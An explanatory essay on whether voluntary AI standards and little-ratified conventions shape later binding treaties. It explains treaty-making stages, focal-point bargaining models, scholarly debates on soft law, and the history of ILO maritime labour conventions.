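# Non-binding and voluntary AI standards as markers for later binding agreements

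## What are soft law, ratification and technical standards?

In 1964 a diplomatic conference at The Hague adopted two uniform laws for international sales contracts, one on the sale itself and one on how buyer and seller form the contract. Nine states ratified each of them, according to the trade treaty database LegaCarta (*Convention Relating to a Uniform Law on the International Sale of Goods* and *Convention Relating to a Uniform Law on the Formation of Contracts*). Pace Law School records that the United Nations later started work on its own sales convention from those two texts. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, now lists 97 parties to the resulting 1980 convention.

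A text that few governments accept can supply the wording for a later agreement that many accept. This is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where governments, international bodies and companies have written many principles, codes and standards but there is very little binding international law. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a research summary on how states govern technology together, judged that non-binding texts were the favoured international tool for AI, at least for the moment. Whether any of them will shape a treaty is partly a question of politics and partly one of legal vocabulary, because words like "signed", "adopted" and "binding" have narrower meanings in treaty law than in news reports.

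### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets the rules for making treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". An agreement's title therefore doesn't determine whether it is a treaty. A treaty can be called a protocol, a charter or a convention, which is the usual word for a treaty open to many states.

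The first stage is negotiation, in which government representatives draft the text and bargain over it. Taking part does not bind a state, which can help write the whole treaty and then decline to join. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, negotiated its AI convention over two years. The talks involved its 46 member states, the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

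The next stage is adoption, which DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines as the formal act that establishes a treaty's form and content. At an international conference, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt a text, unless the same majority chooses another rule, so a treaty can be adopted over the objections of up to a third of them. Adoption creates almost no duties, because under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention only procedural clauses apply from that day, such as those on how states give their consent, what reservations they may make and when the treaty takes effect. Adoption may still be the most important stage for later influence, because it settles a text that anybody can copy.

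States then sign the treaty, a step people often misread. Multilateral treaties usually provide for signature subject to later ratification, which the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) calls simple signature. A state that signs in this way takes on no positive duties. For example, if the treaty requires parties to report every year, a signatory need not report. According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signature authenticates the text, expresses the state's willingness to continue the treaty-making process, and qualifies it to ratify.

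A signatory does take on one duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, which is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. If a treaty would oblige states to return captured archives, a signatory that burned the archives before ratifying would break Article 18, but one that left them in its vaults would not. The duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The article does not list forbidden acts, so when a treaty consists of broad principles, it is hard to say what conduct would defeat its purpose, and the duty probably constrains signatories very little.

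Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts that a treaty binds it. The word is also used for a parliament's vote to approve a treaty, but internationally the state has not consented until its government hands the signed document to the depositary, which keeps the treaty's official text. The EU took both steps to join the Council of Europe's AI convention. Sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reported that the European Parliament had approved the convention by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, and that the EU's Council still had to give final approval. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026, some twenty months after it signed.

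The gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires, which can take considerable work. Under UNIDROIT's *Convention relating to a Uniform Law on the Formation of Contracts* (1964), one of the two Hague texts, each state had to write the uniform law into its own legislation. According to the United Nations handbook, there is generally no deadline for ratifying. Poland signed the UN sales convention in 1981 and ratified it in 1995. Ghana signed on the first day, 11 April 1980, and UNCITRAL still shows no ratification. A state that never signed can often join in a single step, called accession, with the same legal effect, as Japan did in 2008.

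Counts of ratifications can be misleading because states do not always accept the whole treaty. A state may attach a reservation, which excludes or modifies some provisions as they apply to it, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Some treaties also let states opt out of whole parts. Saudi Arabia, for example, joined the sales convention in 2023 but declared that Part III would not bind it.

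The last stage is entry into force, the date on which the treaty starts to bind its parties. This can come long after a state ratifies. The United Kingdom deposited its ratification of the Vienna Convention in June 1971, but the convention did not enter into force until January 1980, eight and a half years later. During such a wait, the negative duty of Article 18 also applies to states that have ratified, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". Most drafters set a threshold for entry into force. Without one, every negotiating state must consent first, which gives each of them a veto.

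Once a treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26) and cannot use their domestic law to justify failing to do so (Article 27). The treaty imposes no obligations on other states without their consent, but Article 38 leaves open that a rule in it may come to bind them as customary international law. This kind of influence differs from supplying the draft of a new agreement and is much harder to establish.

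### Three kinds of text that are easy to confuse

A low-ratification convention is a treaty that states formally adopted but few ratified, or that never entered into force. The AI example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* describes it as the world's first internationally binding legal text on AI. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe member states, but in September 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

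Both descriptions are accurate, because "binding" refers to the type of instrument, not to whether it has taken effect. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio reports, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that for now works mainly as a signal. Canada and Japan, for instance, have signed the treaty and can cite their support, but its duties do not yet apply to them. Two years is not long in treaty-making, and more ratifications may follow.

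Soft law consists of written rules or principles that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them. The lawyer Marco Pasqua defines it similarly in *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance*, as non-binding norms that are meant to influence behaviour but lack direct legal enforcement. The best-known AI example is the AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. More than 40 countries have endorsed these principles, but ratification would not make them binding because nobody wrote them to be ratified.

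How many states accept a text is a separate question from whether it binds them. The recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, applies to all of its member states (194, by K4DD's count) but legally binds none of them. A treaty in force with nine ratifications binds the nine parties that ratified it. Soft law tends to attract more states because, as K4DD points out, it has no built-in penalty for non-compliance, so joining is easy. A long list of endorsers is therefore weaker evidence of commitment than a short list of ratifications. But it may be good evidence that states are familiar with the text, and that familiarity could be what matters when drafters need a definition.

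A technical standard is a specification, issued by a standards body, for building or comparing products, tests or management systems in a consistent way. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its publishers, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), are non-governmental bodies whose members are national standards institutions. Their joint committee on AI dates from 2017, and K4DD counts 60 countries in it, with one vote each. Organisations apply the resulting standards and governments do not sign them, although the committee's membership and voting somewhat resemble those of a treaty conference.

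The boundary between soft law and technical standards is partly a matter of choice. Pasqua lists ISO/IEC 42001 among his examples of soft law, which is right on a broad definition because a standard has no legal force of its own. But the distinction is useful for studying influence on treaties. Soft law can enter a treaty as wording when negotiators copy a principle. Lawmakers can also incorporate a technical standard by reference, which means naming it in a law or treaty to give it legal effect without rewriting it.

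### States make treaties, companies make promises

The Vienna Convention covers treaties between states. International organisations can also make treaties, which is how the EU could ratify the AI convention, but companies cannot. Microsoft signed a cooperation agreement on human rights and AI with the Council of Europe in 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but this does not make it a party to the AI convention.

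A treaty applies to companies through the states that join it. Parties to the AI convention must address the risks from private actors' use of AI under Article 3, but they have some freedom in how they do so. When the EU ratified the convention, it attached a declaration on this point, which the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces.

Much of the non-binding guidance on AI comes from companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law obliges it to keep. Microsoft has a Responsible AI Standard, and IBM has an AI ethics board. The Partnership on AI, a body set up by large technology companies, issues guidance on deploying powerful models, but Pasqua observes that it has no supervisory authority over anyone who ignores it. Some texts, such as the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, come from an intergovernmental process but address the organisations that build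 advanced AI systems.

"Few accept" means different things for different kinds of standard. For a convention, acceptance means ratification, which anyone can check in a public register. For principles it means endorsement, for a technical standard it means use, and for a company's promise it may mean only that rivals have said something similar. Comparisons across these cases are therefore loose. Company promises also need more rewriting than a little-ratified treaty before they can go into a binding international agreement. The treaty is already written as clauses addressed to states, whereas a company's promise describes what the firm will do, and a government has to turn that into a duty first.

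### What would make an early text a marker

A marker is a text that later negotiators start from, or that others use to judge the negotiators' work, even if few accepted it. The record of the UN deliberations is enough to establish that the 1964 sales laws meet the first part of this definition. A text that isn't the working draft can still meet the second part if delegates or critics keep asking why a new proposal falls short of it.

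The claim that unpopular standards become markers for later agreements can be strong or weak. The strong claim is that the early text changed the later agreement, which would otherwise have read differently or not existed. The weak claim is only that the early text came first. This is nearly always true, since somebody has usually written about a subject before states conclude a treaty on it, but it gives no one a reason to work on a standard that few will accept.

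Dates alone can support only the weak form. Shared wording is better evidence, but both texts may have drawn on the same older source. For example, CISG-online's *1964 Hague Sales Laws (ULF & ULIS)* traces much of the UN sales convention's content to preparatory work that UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute, had begun in the 1930s and that also produced the 1964 laws. It is not obvious how much of that content to credit to the two adopted laws and how much to the thirty years of work behind them. The best evidence is a drafting record that shows which document negotiators had in front of them and what they did with it.

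An earlier text can influence a later one through the clauses negotiators change as well as those they copy. Pace Law School notes that some articles of the UN convention resemble their 1964 predecessors while others differ. If negotiators changed a clause because the old version had put states off, the old version still shaped the result. Where a concept did carry over, the debates, commentaries and court decisions on the 1964 laws can still be relevant to interpreting the newer convention.

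Claims about AI texts often fall between the two forms. Pasqua makes a claim of the strong kind, arguing that ideas from soft law directly informed binding rules. He traces the EU AI Act's requirements on transparency and accountability to an EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines. But these ideas are so general that a legislature might well have arrived at them anyway. A distinctive definition or numerical threshold that reappeared in the law would be much stronger evidence of influence.

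His other example, the preparatory work for the Council of Europe's convention, raises a separate problem. The organisation wanted a treaty and commissioned papers on what it might contain, so it is no surprise that the papers had some influence on it. The harder and more interesting cases are texts that were meant to win wide acceptance in their own right and did not.

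## How can a standard that few accept shape a later negotiation?

Treaty negotiators rarely start from nothing. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, make this point about fields where several international bodies have overlapping rules, and it probably holds more widely. An older text can affect the talks in five ways. It can be the option that everybody expects to settle on, or it can serve as the working draft. It can show which clauses states refuse. The people who applied it may write and run the new rules. A court may cite it as evidence that a rule already exists as custom. None of these strictly requires wide acceptance, though some work much better with it.

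### The text that everyone expects

A focal point is an option that parties choose because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. People expected others to think of the station, even though it had no special merit as a meeting place.

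Unlike Schelling's strangers, who did not care where they met, states usually care which text they adopt. Shaffer and Pollack, following the political scientist Stephen Krasner, model this with a game called Battle of the Sexes. A couple want to go on holiday together, but one prefers the mountains and the other the beach. Neither has a reason to cheat once they have agreed (unlike players in the prisoner's dilemma), so their only difficulty is choosing where to go.

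Suppose states A and B must choose between text X and text Y. A does better under X and B under Y, but both get nothing unless they choose the same one.

| | B chooses X | B chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses X | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| A chooses Y | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

Matching on X and matching on Y are both stable, because either state would lose by switching alone, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one outcome over the other. In a third equilibrium, each state picks at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between X and Y. If A picks X with probability p, B expects 2p from choosing X and 3(1 − p) from choosing Y, which are equal when p is 0.6. By the same calculation, B picks X with probability 0.4. They match on X 24% of the time (0.6 × 0.4) and on Y another 24% (0.4 × 0.6), so they succeed in 48% of cases. Each expects 0.24 × 3 + 0.24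 × 2 = 1.2, which is less than it would get if both chose the same text.

Suppose an earlier conference adopted X, and both governments know it. Each then expects the other to choose X. B would prefer that both chose Y, but it chooses X and gets 2 because choosing Y alone would get it 0. The conference changed B's expectations without changing its payoffs or persuading it that X is the better text.

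This calculation doesn't depend on how many states ratified X, so an unpopular text can in principle be a focal point. But the short list of ratifications is also public. If B openly refused X ten years ago, A knows this and has less reason to expect B to choose it now. So this route seems most plausible for texts that states neglected rather than rejected, and for texts with no competitor in their field.

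It also fails if B has a good enough alternative. Say B can leave the talks and keep its own national rules:

- If leaving is worth 1.5, B would rather leave than take a gamble worth 1.2, but it will stay and accept X at 2. Here the earlier text rescues an agreement.
- If leaving is worth 2.4, B refuses X however obvious a choice it is. B would still accept Y, and A may give way, since 2 is better than nothing.
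- If leaving is worth more than 3, B will accept neither text.

Powerful states can change these numbers. According to Shaffer and Pollack, Krasner's list of their methods includes deciding who may take part, moving first to establish a standard, and using threats and promises to link the talks to other issues. For example, A could offer B a trade concession that lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and raises B's by 0.5. X would then be worth 2.5 to each, and B would accept it even with an alternative worth 2.4.

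The game leaves out the months that delegates spend talking to each other, so the 48% is not an estimate of how often treaty talks succeed. Talking does not remove the conflict over terms, however, and that conflict may be sharper when the result will be binding. The political scientist James Fearon argued that states bargain harder over rules they expect to live with for a long time. If the payoffs are annual and the agreement would run for twenty years, X gives B a total of 40. Y would give B 42 over the same period, even if the first six years passed with no agreement. B may therefore hold out, and a focal point probably has less influence on a binding treaty than on a declaration that states can easily revise.

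### The draft on the table

A standard that few accept can also become the working draft for a later negotiation, because reusing an old text takes less work than writing a new one. A delegate who dislikes a clause must then propose other words, explain them and find support. Since time is short, many clauses survive because no one cares enough to fight over them. I expect this to matter most for definitions and procedural articles, where governments seem to have little at stake at the time.

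The rules of procedure determine how hard a clause is to remove. In a conference of 90 states that requires a two-thirds majority for amendments, 31 states can keep a clause that the other 59 want to change. If the conference also votes on each clause separately under the same rule, 31 states can remove it by voting against it. Under consensus, any state can block an amendment, but it can also block the whole text.

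A draft's influence also depends on who backs it. Richard Steinberg, a legal scholar quoted by Shaffer and Pollack, studied the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). By his account, the United States and the European side agreed on an approach in 1990 and from then on dominated the drafting of "texts that would be difficult to amend". Those texts were hard to change partly because of who backed them. A text that few states accepted usually lacks such backers, so it needs a chair, a secretariat or a determined group of governments to put it forward.

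Private rules can serve as drafts too. Bankers working through the International Chamber of Commerce wrote rules for letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay a seller. The lawyer Janet Levit traced how those rules later entered an UNCITRAL convention. This is good evidence that treaty drafters borrow from texts no state has ratified, but bankers had used the rules for decades, so they were already widely accepted. In AI, Johnson and Bowman (2021) note in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance* that the G20's principles of June 2019 drew substantially on those the OECD had released a month earlier. Both sets of principles are non-binding, and borrowing between such texts is much easier than writing a binding duty.

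### The clauses states refused

A convention's failure can give later negotiators useful information. When B refuses X, which is worth 2 to B, A learns that B's alternative is worth more. Suppose the alternative is worth 2.4, and one clause lowers X's value to B by 0.5 while raising its value to A by only 0.2. Without the clause, the text is worth 2.8 to A and 2.5 to B, so B will sign. Before the refusal, A may not have known that the clause was the obstacle, or that B's objection was more than a bargaining position.

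Influencing a later negotiation is perhaps the most credible way for a convention with few ratifications to have an effect, since it doesn't require popularity. Drafters reworked the 1964 Hague sales laws before 1980, and the International Labour Organization merged dozens of older seafarers' conventions into one treaty in 2006. In both cases, the drafting record is needed to establish whether refusals to ratify guided the changes.

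A missing ratification is ambiguous. A government may object to a clause, or it may lack parliamentary time, staff or interest. For example, Johnson and Bowman point out that Canada, the United States and Australia had not ratified the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in genetically modified organisms, by 2021, and that fewer than 50 states had joined its supplementary agreement on liability. Liability may have been the unpopular part, but it is impossible to tell from the numbers alone. A declaration that excludes a named part of a treaty, such as Saudi Arabia's exclusion of Part III of the sales convention, is far more informative.

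Dropping the clauses that states refused can also make a standard less effective. If states object to inspections, for example, a revision without inspections may attract many more states but achieve much less.

### The people who know how to apply it

A state that applies a standard needs inspectors who can check for breaches, lawyers who can advise on it and officials who can answer complaints. When treaty talks open, ministries are likely to send some of these people, who know which definitions caused trouble. Joining also costs less for a state that already employs them. In the game, this lower cost raises the value of X to that state and makes refusal less likely.

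Several scholars whom Shaffer and Pollack discuss support parts of this argument. David Trubek and his co-authors hold that governments using soft law learn through peer review, benchmarking and exchanges of good practice, and that non-binding standards can harden once uncertainty falls. John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos studied thirteen fields of business regulation and found that modelling, in which regulators and experts copy an existing example, was important in all of them. Terence Halliday and Bruce Carruthers argue that the people who must carry out an agreement often had no part in negotiating it, and that agreements that ignore their interests tend to fail in practice. This is a reason to include experienced officials in the talks.

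Few people gain this experience from an unpopular standard, and they may come from the same few countries. Johnson and Bowman describe the ISO committee on nanotechnology, which had 39 participating members and had published 95 standards by November 2021. They consider this a limited group, and many of its members also shape nanotechnology policy elsewhere. Many of the large states on the committee also take part in the ISO/IEC committee on AI. These experts can carry ideas from one forum to the next, but delegates from absent countries may see the standard as other countries' project. It is also hard to prove that an official learned the job from an international text rather than from national law.

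### Courts and custom

Customary international law consists of rules that states follow in practice because they believe the law requires it. Ku and Diehl (2009), in *International Law*, explain that UN resolutions generally do not bind states but can be evidence of custom. They also summarise the lawyer Anthea Roberts's argument that modern custom rests less on what states do over time and more on what their leaders and officials declare. If she is right, declarations have a better chance of becoming law than they once did. This shift helps a convention less if few states ratify it, because an open refusal to join is also a statement about what the law should be.

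A ruling on custom can alter later negotiations by making it less attractive to walk away. If B might already be bound by the duty, leaving the talks no longer guarantees that it stays free of it. The value to B of leaving could fall from 2.4 to 1.9, for instance, and X, worth 2, would become acceptable. The ruling can also affect states outside the case. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, argue that tribunals' decisions, apart from settling the dispute between the parties, are non-binding interpretations of binding rules, yet they affect every state subject to the rule.

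Courts can decline to recognise a non-binding principle as law. The precautionary principle holds that governments should not wait for full scientific certainty before acting against serious environmental damage. The UN General Assembly proclaimed it in the 1982 World Charter for Nature, and the 1992 Rio Declaration repeated it. When it was raised as a defence in WTO disputes over hormone-treated meat and genetically modified crops, the United States vigorously opposed its recognition. The panels refused to decide whether it was customary international law, and the panel in the crops case noted that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as such. Shaffer and Pollack think the WTO cases arguably held back the principle's development into binding law. Since this principle had broad formal support, a text that few states accepted would probably be even harder to establish in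 court.

### Do soft texts lead to treaties or work against them?

Scholars disagree about how often soft law prepares the way for binding law. In 2000, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal set out an influential version of the optimistic view. They classed law as harder or softer by whether it binds, how precise it is, and how much authority it gives a third party, such as a court, to interpret it. Even a binding treaty can therefore be soft. UNESCO's 2005 convention on cultural diversity is formally binding, but it asks mainly for best efforts and lets states opt out of its conciliation procedure.

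Abbott and Snidal see soft law as sometimes a step toward harder law and often preferable in itself, because it is easier to negotiate and change. In a 2004 chapter they describe three pathways, which states can combine. States may begin with a broad framework convention and add detail, begin with a small group and admit more members, or begin with a non-binding text and later make its commitments binding. On the small-group pathway, a convention in force with few parties may be an early stage of a larger agreement, though it looks like a failure if its drafters wanted universal membership.

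In 1983, the French international lawyer Prosper Weil feared that norms with varying degrees of legal force could destabilise the whole system of international law, and he denied that a growing stock of soft norms strengthened it. Jan Klabbers later argued that law cannot be more or less binding, and that officials can use soft law as a smokescreen. These objections apply to the routes above, which depend on some blurring of the line between binding and non-binding norms. A government that endorses a declaration because it is not binding may feel cheated when a court or treaty drafter treats the endorsement as a partial commitment.

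Food standards offer some support for Weil. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's work on international standards was once largely technical. Shaffer and Pollack found that it became more contentious and less deliberative after states realised that others could use the Commission's decisions against them in WTO disputes. The prospect of later legal use had made the non-binding text harder to write. That falls well short of destabilising international law, but it means that advocates who advertise a declaration as the first step to a treaty may weaken the declaration.

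Shaffer and Pollack take a third position. They stress that legal texts have no agency of their own, so they ask who uses them and for what purpose. In their account, soft and hard law tend to build on each other when powerful states agree. International agreements on the ozone layer and on foreign bribery both began with soft instruments, and binding treaties followed once EU members came to favour them. Soft and hard law tend to work against each other when powerful states disagree about who gains and who loses, especially if several international bodies cover the subject and the losing side can take its case to another one.

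Their example, trade in films and television, shows both patterns. In the Uruguay Round, the United States wanted open markets for these products and the EU wanted an exception for culture, but neither fully succeeded. European governments then adopted a Council of Europe declaration on cultural diversity in 2000, UNESCO followed with a global declaration in 2001, and 148 countries backed a binding convention in 2005, with only the United States and Israel opposed. From UNESCO's perspective, this is a clear case of soft law becoming hard law, but from the WTO's it is an attempt to weaken existing trade rules. Shaffer and Pollack (2011) describe a similar use of soft law against long-standing binding norms on nuclear weapons and humanitarian intervention, which they think made the law less clear.

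Abbott and Snidal and Shaffer and Pollack agree that soft law hardens in some cases but not all. They disagree about how typical the successes are. Shaffer and Pollack suspect that earlier scholars drew too many of their cases from fields where the United States and the EU agreed. This criticism is serious, and it applies to any list of early texts that later became treaties. But Shaffer and Pollack's own examples come largely from trade-related disputes, so they may be skewed the other way. Only a count that included texts that never led to binding agreements could show how often soft law hardens. Shaffer and Pollack's conditional answer still seems the most useful of the three, because it gives a reason to expect success in one field and failure in another.

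### How an early text can hold back a stronger one

The simplest danger is that a weak text satisfies the demand for action. After an accident or a scandal, ministers can sign a declaration and tell voters that they have responded. In the game, this makes refusing a treaty more attractive to B. If B's alternative was worth 1.5 with no agreement of any kind, a declaration that brings some coordination and political credit might raise it to 2.2. B would then refuse X, which it would have accepted before the declaration.

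The influence of such standards on later negotiations is hard to demonstrate from history, because soft law often appears where a treaty was already out of reach. John Kirton and Michael Trebilcock, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, see soft law as a second-best option that governments create when talks on hard law have failed. If a field has many declarations and no treaty, a treaty may have been impossible from the start.

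In *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions*, Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen would prefer a treaty on AI but recommend putting soft-law mechanisms in place first, since governance cannot wait and negotiators can build on them later. They argue that a non-binding text lets states test commitments before formalising them, and cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a precedent. They also acknowledge that some states dismiss soft law as weak. Such states are unlikely to accept a declaration as a substitute for a treaty, however, so their attitude offers some protection against complacency.

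A weak text can also keep later rules weak, because states that want stronger ones must argue for changes. Johnson and Bowman see this risk in framework conventions, which use broad aims to attract many members and leave the detail for later. They count the World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention as a success, partly because it dealt with a narrow problem and rested on strong scientific evidence. The UN climate convention had a more mixed record. Its Kyoto Protocol struggled to win the participation of major emitters, though the later Paris Agreement did better. If influential parties resist stronger duties, the regime can stay weak for a long time.

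Vague wording can hide the same problem. The United States and the EU disagree about how to treat dominant firms, and a working group of competition authorities could produce only very general recommendations. A later negotiator who started from that text would have wording that both sides accept, but it would not settle how to treat dominant firms.

Finally, states that dislike a text can write a rival. If one group of states has adopted X and another has adopted Y, neither is the obvious choice, and the two players are back to a gamble worth 1.2 each. The rival may also be binding. In the 1970s developing countries passed UN General Assembly resolutions asserting their right to decide how much compensation to pay for property they expropriated. From the early 1980s the United States signed more than forty bilateral investment treaties that gave investors much stronger protection. Developing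 countries had the votes to pass the resolutions, but the United States could offer access to its market and negotiate with one country at a time. Any influence the resolutions had on those treaties came from giving the United States something to counter.

### Three tests of influence

The first test of influence is shared wording, and distinctive words are stronger evidence than general ones. In an invented example, a treaty drafted from an earlier text would call for "transparency" 80% of the time, and a treaty drafted without it would do so 40% of the time. Finding the word doubles the odds of influence, so someone who thought influence 50% likely should now think it about 67% likely. An unusual numerical threshold might appear in 60% of treaties drafted from the text and in 3% of the others. Finding it multiplies the odds by twenty and should move the same person from 50% to about 95%.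 Even then, both texts could have taken the threshold from an older source, as with the sales laws.

The second test is whether a record shows that negotiators used the text. The best evidence is a working paper that names it as the basis for discussion, a secretariat's table comparing old and new clauses, or an amendment that a delegate justified by referring to it. Later recollections are weaker evidence, especially from organisations that would like credit for the treaty. For some routes, most of the evidence has to come from this test. If negotiators dropped a clause because states had refused it, there is no shared wording to find, and the only record of an inspector's experience may be a name on a list of delegates.

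The third test is that no other explanation fits better. The same scandal may have prompted both texts, or the same lawyers may have drafted them. Often the strongest alternative explanation is that powerful states got what they wanted. The political scientist Daniel Drezner regards agreement among the great powers as both necessary and sufficient for effective global regulation. If he is right, a treaty that matches what the United States and the EU already wanted is weak evidence that the earlier text influenced it. Clauses that follow the earlier text even though a powerful state had asked for something else are stronger evidence.

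The same tests apply to the claim that a non-binding text prevented a treaty, except that there is no treaty wording to compare. The evidence must then come from the record, especially whether governments that had been open to binding talks cited the existing declaration as their reason for not starting them.

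## What happened to international labour conventions that few countries ratified?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) probably offers the best historical test of these ideas. This UN agency dates from 1919, its conventions now run to number 193, and many of them have few ratifications. According to the ILO's *The role of technology in shaping treaty-making practice*, all the preparatory work on its standards is online, so researchers can often check whether the drafters of a later convention worked from an earlier one.

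### How the ILO makes a convention

The International Labour Conference, which meets every year in Geneva, adopts the conventions. Each member state can send four voting delegates: two from the government, one from employers and one from workers. Delegates vote individually, so a workers' delegate can support a convention that their government opposes.

Drafting normally takes two annual sessions. ILO staff first ask governments, employers' organisations and unions what a new standard should contain, then prepare a text from the answers. At the Conference, a committee of all three groups reviews the draft. Delegates file amendments in English, French or Spanish, staff translate them, and the committee debates each one. In the full Conference's final vote, a convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions.

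If all 187 member states sent full delegations, employers and workers would hold half of the 748 votes. If they all voted in favour, a convention would need the support of only 63 governments to pass. This rarely happens because employers and workers often disagree, but a big majority at the Conference is still weak evidence that governments will ratify. Some governments also vote for conventions they have no plans to join.

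ILO conventions have no signature stage. The ILO also doesn't accept reservations, because it holds that a government should not be able to change on its own terms that employers and workers helped negotiate. Any flexibility has to be in the convention itself, for instance as a part that states may leave out. Most conventions need only two ratifications to enter into force.

### What states owe when they do not ratify

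Unlike states that stay out of an ordinary treaty, ILO members that do not ratify a convention still have some duties relating to it, even if they voted against it. These duties come from Article 19 of the ILO's constitution.

The government must submit the new convention to the "competent authority", usually the national parliament, within a year of the end of the session, or within 18 months in exceptional cases. The government may recommend against ratification, but it must then tell the ILO's Director-General what it has done. If the country does not ratify, its only remaining duty is to report when the Governing Body, the ILO's executive council, asks it to. The government must then describe its law and practice on the subject and explain what prevents or delays ratification.

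The Governing Body chooses a subject for these reports each year. The Committee of Experts, a group of independent jurists, uses them to write a General Survey covering states that ratified the relevant conventions and states that did not. Drafters therefore have governments' own explanations for not ratifying. The 2005 survey on hours of work, for example, concluded that two old conventions no longer fully suited modern working patterns and that a growing number of countries found them too rigid.

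Some governments do not reply, and the explanations others give are not always reliable. A government can blame a technical conflict with its labour code when it really objects to the cost. Even so, no other treaty system discussed so far regularly collects governments' reasons for refusing to ratify.

### How unevenly states ratify

All 187 members of the International Labour Organization (ILO) have ratified its 1999 convention on the worst forms of child labour, but most conventions have far fewer ratifications. The ILO has registered a little over 8,000 ratifications, an average in the low forties per convention. The typical convention probably has fewer, because a small group of "fundamental" conventions pulls the average up.

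| Convention | Year | Ratifications |
|---|---|---|
| Worst forms of child labour (No. 182) | 1999 | 187 |
| Maritime Labour Convention | 2006 | more than 100 |
| Violence and harassment (No. 190) | 2019 | 54 |
| Hours of work in industry (No. 1) | 1919 | 52 |
| Domestic workers (No. 189) | 2011 | 40 |
| Indigenous and tribal peoples (No. 169) | 1989 | 24 |
| Seafarers' hours and manning (No. 180) | 1996 | about 20 |
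| Forty-hour week (No. 47) | 1935 | 15 |

Armenpress' *Armenia becomes 54th ILO member state to ratify the Convention* gives the figure for No. 190. ABC Color's *OIT* (2026) gives the count for No. 189 and describes its ratification as very limited. That is fair compared with the ILO's whole membership, but forty ratifications is close to the average for an ILO convention. A low count alone therefore doesn't show that a convention failed, and it isn't a sound basis for choosing cases. The clearest failures are conventions that never took effect.

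### Four conventions on work at sea

In 1936 the Conference adopted Convention No. 57 on hours of work and manning at sea. It adopted new versions in 1946 (No. 76), 1949 (No. 93) and 1958 (No. 109), which also covered wages. None of the four entered into force.

The wage clause looks like an obvious obstacle to ratification. The 1946 text set a minimum monthly wage of 16 British pounds or 64 US dollars for an able seaman, an experienced deck hand. Britain devalued the pound in 1949, and by 1958 the minimum was 25 pounds or 70 dollars, an increase of 56% in pounds but only 9% in dollars. Treaties take years to negotiate and ratify, so they are poorly suited to setting wages in specific currency amounts.

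The drafters seem to have noticed the problem, because the 1958 text let a state exclude the part on wages when it ratified, and then accept that part as having only the force of a recommendation. A refusal to ratify should make this kind of fix possible, but the fix didn't work. The conventions were also harder than most to bring into force, because they required ratifications from a set number of named shipping nations with large fleets, so ratification by a few smaller states was not enough.

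The Conference returned to the subject in 1996. The agenda item was the revision of No. 109, so the failed convention was the formal starting point. Delegates put hours and manning into a new convention, No. 180, and wages into a non-binding recommendation. No. 180 entered into force in 2002, though only about twenty states ratified it.

Ten years after No. 180, the Conference adopted the Maritime Labour Convention by 314 votes to none, with four abstentions. The new convention expressly revised 37 older instruments, including the four failed conventions and No. 180. It has been in force since August 2013, and more than 100 states have ratified it. The ILO withdrew those five older instruments in 2021.

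### What survived of the rules on hours

The rules on hours changed much more between 1958 and 1996 than between 1996 and 2006.

| | No. 109 (1958) | No. 180 (1996) | Maritime Labour Convention (2006) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal working day | 8 hours at sea on long-distance ships | 8 hours, with a weekly day of rest | 8 hours, with a weekly day of rest |
| Upper limit on work | None; extra hours counted as overtime | 14 hours in any 24 and 72 in any 7 days | Same as 1996 |
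| Alternative limit, as minimum rest | None | 10 hours in any 24 and 77 in any 7 days | Same as 1996 |
| Overtime pay | At least 1.25 times basic pay, binding | At least 1.25 times, in a separate recommendation | At least 1.25 times, in a non-binding guideline |

The shared wording is very strong evidence that the 2006 drafters took their limits from No. 180. They kept all four numbers, the choice between limiting work and guaranteeing rest, and the rule that seafarers may take their daily rest in no more than two periods, one of them at least six hours long.

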